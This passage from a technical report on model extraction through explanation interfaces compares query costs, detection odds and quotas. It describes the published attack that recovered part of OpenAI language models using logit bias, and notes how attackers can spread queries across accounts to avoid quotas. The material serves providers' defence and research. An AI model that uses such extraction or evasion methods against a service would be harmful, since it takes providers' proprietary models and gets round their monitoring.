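| 100-fold (small convolutional networks) | 1% | 10% | 150% |
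| 10-fold (VGG11 and ResNet-18) | 10% | 100% | 1,500% |
| 8-fold (MEGEX on CIFAR-10) | 13% | 31% | 323% |

The last row does better than the simple rule predicts because MEGEX needs gradients for only one query in six, to update its generator. The other five return only scores and cost the normal price. If a fraction $\varphi$ of the queries needs explanations, the attack is cheaper than scores alone whenever

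$$r < 1 + \frac{S-1}{\varphi}.$$

With $S = 8$ and $\varphi = 1/6$, MEGEX breaks even when an explained query costs 43 times as much as a prediction. It therefore remains profitable if a provider charges ten times as much, even though $S$ is then smaller than $r$. Compared with the original DFME results, though, the saving is at most fourfold, and the break-even price falls to 19 times the price of a prediction.

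The price of an explained query also depends on how many maps it returns. In the experiments of Milli and colleagues, each query probably returned a map for every class. Priced at cost, a query returning ten maps would be about 21 times as expensive as a prediction, so the 100-fold saving in queries would still lower the total cost, but the tenfold saving on VGG11 and ResNet-18 would not. A query returning a map for only one class would be three times as expensive as a prediction, but the tenfold saving would probably shrink too, and nobody has measured by how much.

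The 150-fold column reflects the computation needed for integrated gradients, but the savings in the table come from raw gradients. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who used integrated gradients in MEGEX would pay more for each explained query and get a worse copy than by using scores.

Costly inputs make explanations more attractive. Including them, the condition for saving money becomes

$$S > \frac{p_e + a}{p_s + a},$$

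where $p_e$ and $p_s$ are the prices with and without an explanation. If an input costs as much as a prediction, and an explained query costs ten times as much as a prediction, the right-hand side is 5.5, so a tenfold saving nearly halves the cost. For a lender, inputs may be the largest cost of all. If preparing a believable loan application costs 50 dollars, recovering the lender's model from scores takes four applications and 200 dollars, while one application with a gradient and a score is enough.

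### Small bills for small models

The price of queries does little to prevent the copying of small models. Google charges 2 to 20 cents per thousand predictions for some forecasting models, with lower rates at higher volumes. The next table uses the middle rate of 10 cents. Forecasting is a different task from image classification, so the amounts only indicate the scale of the cost.

| Copy | Scores only | Gradients at the same price | Gradients at ten times the price |
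|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST convolutional network, 95% accurate | $0.10 | $0.001 | $0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 convolutional network | $1.00 | $0.01 | $0.10 |
| Two-layer network with 32 hidden units, exact | $30 to $60 | $0.12 | $1.22 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, generated inputs, 81% accurate | $2,000 | $250 | $625 |

Explanations reduce the number of queries 100-fold on the small convolutional networks but save only cents. They save a significant amount of money on the attack with generated inputs, even though they reduce queries only eightfold. The third row uses measured attacks for scores, but for gradient queries it uses the proof, which nobody had run as an attack.

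For the first two copies, training can easily cost more than the queries. Google rents one of its cheaper graphics processors, with a small machine to run it, for about 62 cents an hour, the price of 6,200 predictions at the rate above. Matching gradients also slows each training step. An extra hour of training for the CIFAR-10 copy would cancel most of the 99 cents saved on queries.

A provider shouldn't rely on the price of explanations to protect a small model. To make the gradient attack on the MNIST logistic regression unprofitable, it would have to charge nearly 800 times as much for a gradient as for a prediction, and honest customers would pay that price too. Even then, the attacker could copy the model from 785 prediction scores for about 8 cents.

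### Detection and quotas

Sending fewer queries also makes the attacker less likely to be detected. Suppose, for illustration, that each query has a one in 10,000 chance of raising an alarm, and that the attacker would lose 10,000 dollars if caught. Copying the CIFAR-10 convolutional network takes 10,000 score queries, which gives a 63 per cent chance of detection and an expected loss of about 6,300 dollars. With 100 gradient queries, the chance is 1 per cent and the expected loss about 100 dollars. Whenever being caught is expensive, this reduction in expected loss is much larger than the difference in query prices.

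This advantage can disappear if few honest customers ask for explanations. If a request with an explanation is 100 times as likely to raise an alarm as one without, the two attacks have the same chance of detection. A provider can make the attack that uses explanations easier to detect by limiting what outsiders may have explained. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* advises users who want to understand a model's overall behaviour to combine attributions over a whole data set. Developers therefore have reason to request thousands of explanations, but a loan applicant needs an explanation only of their own application.

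Request quotas are a common defence, but a quota that stops customers from copying a model using its scores may not stop them from copying it using gradients. Suppose a provider allows 100,000 requests per customer per month to protect a network with 784 inputs and 32 hidden units. The published attacks that use scores took at least 301,000 queries, which would take one customer four months. The gradient algorithm's guarantee requires at most 1,218 queries, about 1 per cent of the monthly allowance.

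Limiting the numbers returned instead of the requests made would treat score-based and gradient-based attackers more equally. If the provider allows 100,000 numbers a month, and an answer with a gradient and a score contains 785, a customer gets 127 explanations a month. The 1,218 queries would then take ten months. Neither quota rules out a more efficient attack, because the theoretical minimum is about 25,000 numbers, whether they are scores or gradients.

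Oksuz and colleagues also warn against relying on query volume alone. An attacker can spread queries over many accounts, and an attack that needs few queries can look like ordinary use. Checking customers' identities makes extra accounts harder to get. With a quota of 100,000 requests per account, the score attack on the 32-unit network needs four accounts to finish within a month, while the gradient attack needs one.

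### The price of part of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, Daniel Paleka and others recovered the last layer of two OpenAI language models, Ada and Babbage, for less than 20 dollars, even though the service returned no explanations.

A language model's last layer multiplies a list of $h$ internal numbers by a matrix $W$ to produce one raw score for each word piece in the vocabulary. Every set of raw scores is therefore a weighted sum of the $h$ columns of $W$. Because the vocabulary is much larger than $h$, an attacker who collects more than $h$ sets can see that they span only $h$ dimensions, which reveals $h$. The span also determines $W$ up to a change of coordinates. For the same reason, SmoothGrad can hide only a limited amount about a two-layer network.

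The attack found that $h$ was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. Ada's vocabulary has about 50,000 word pieces, so its last layer alone has about 51 million weights. The researchers also found $h$ for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger model that OpenAI offered at the time, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than 2,000 dollars.

The services returned scores for only the few most likely word pieces, but users could add a bias to any word piece to bring its score into view. If each answer shows five scores, a full set takes about 10,000 requests, so Ada takes about 10 million requests and Babbage about 20 million. Because each request was so short, the total cost was still under 20 dollars.

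After the researchers reported the attack to OpenAI and Google, both companies changed their interfaces in ways that made it harder. The attack recovers only the last layer, a small part of a language model that can't produce text without the layers before it, so it doesn't give anyone a working copy. But it shows that tens of millions of queries can be affordable. A provider who assumes that exact recovery is practical only with explanations may therefore overlook what an attacker can learn from the scores it already returns.

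### The same attacker with and without the explanation

Because scores can reveal so much, a successful attack on a service that returns explanations doesn't show that the explanations caused the leak. Oksuz and colleagues propose measuring the marginal leakage, the difference that explanations make when everything else stays the same:

$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q).$$

$M$ is a measure of success, such as the copy's fidelity, and $A$ is the attack. The attacker receives predictions $o$, has auxiliary data and knowledge $K$, and can send $Q$ queries. The two terms differ only in the explanations $e$.

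The marginal leakage can depend heavily on the number of queries. Take a logistic regression with 30 features whose service returns precise probabilities and SHAP values for the raw score. With two queries, an attacker with the SHAP values can recover the model exactly, while an attacker with only the probabilities has two equations for 31 unknowns. With 31 queries, both recover it exactly and the marginal leakage is zero. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting fidelity over a range of query counts and comparing how many queries each attacker needs for the same fidelity, which in this example is 2 with SHAP values and 31 without.

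The data an attacker already has matters as much. In tabular experiments by Magara and colleagues, LIME's bin edges helped attackers who had no edges, but not those who could compute their own from similar data. A provider whose customers all hold such data can expect its explanations to leak less additional information than a provider whose training data has no public equivalent.

The predictions in $o$ need the same care. A provider might hide its probabilities and return only a class label with SHAP values or integrated gradients. Complete attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and a reference value, so the explanation reveals the hidden score up to a constant. Most of the marginal leakage could then come from the score rather than the individual attributions, and rounding the probabilities elsewhere in the interface would do little to reduce it.

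Keeping the attack $A$ fixed makes the comparison fair, but it can exaggerate the leakage if $A$ uses scores badly, as the reproduced DFME did in the comparison with MEGEX. A provider deciding whether to release explanations should compare the best attack that uses them with the best attack that doesn't. Oksuz and colleagues similarly argue that a provider whose service returns several outputs should test the strongest attack on all of them together.

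They also ask researchers to state whether a query count refers to requests or to model evaluations. AUTOLYCUS copied a model of patient records with 100 queries, but if each answer is a LIME explanation with the default 5,000 altered rows, the provider evaluates its model 500,000 times. On a service that charges for machine time, those 100 queries could cost as much as 500,000 predictions.

Few published comparisons meet these conditions, because new attacks often add explanations while also changing the training method, the auxiliary data and the choice of queries. Oksuz and colleagues call for a benchmark that fixes the task and the attacker's knowledge and varies only whether the interface returns labels, scores, feature importances or counterfactuals.
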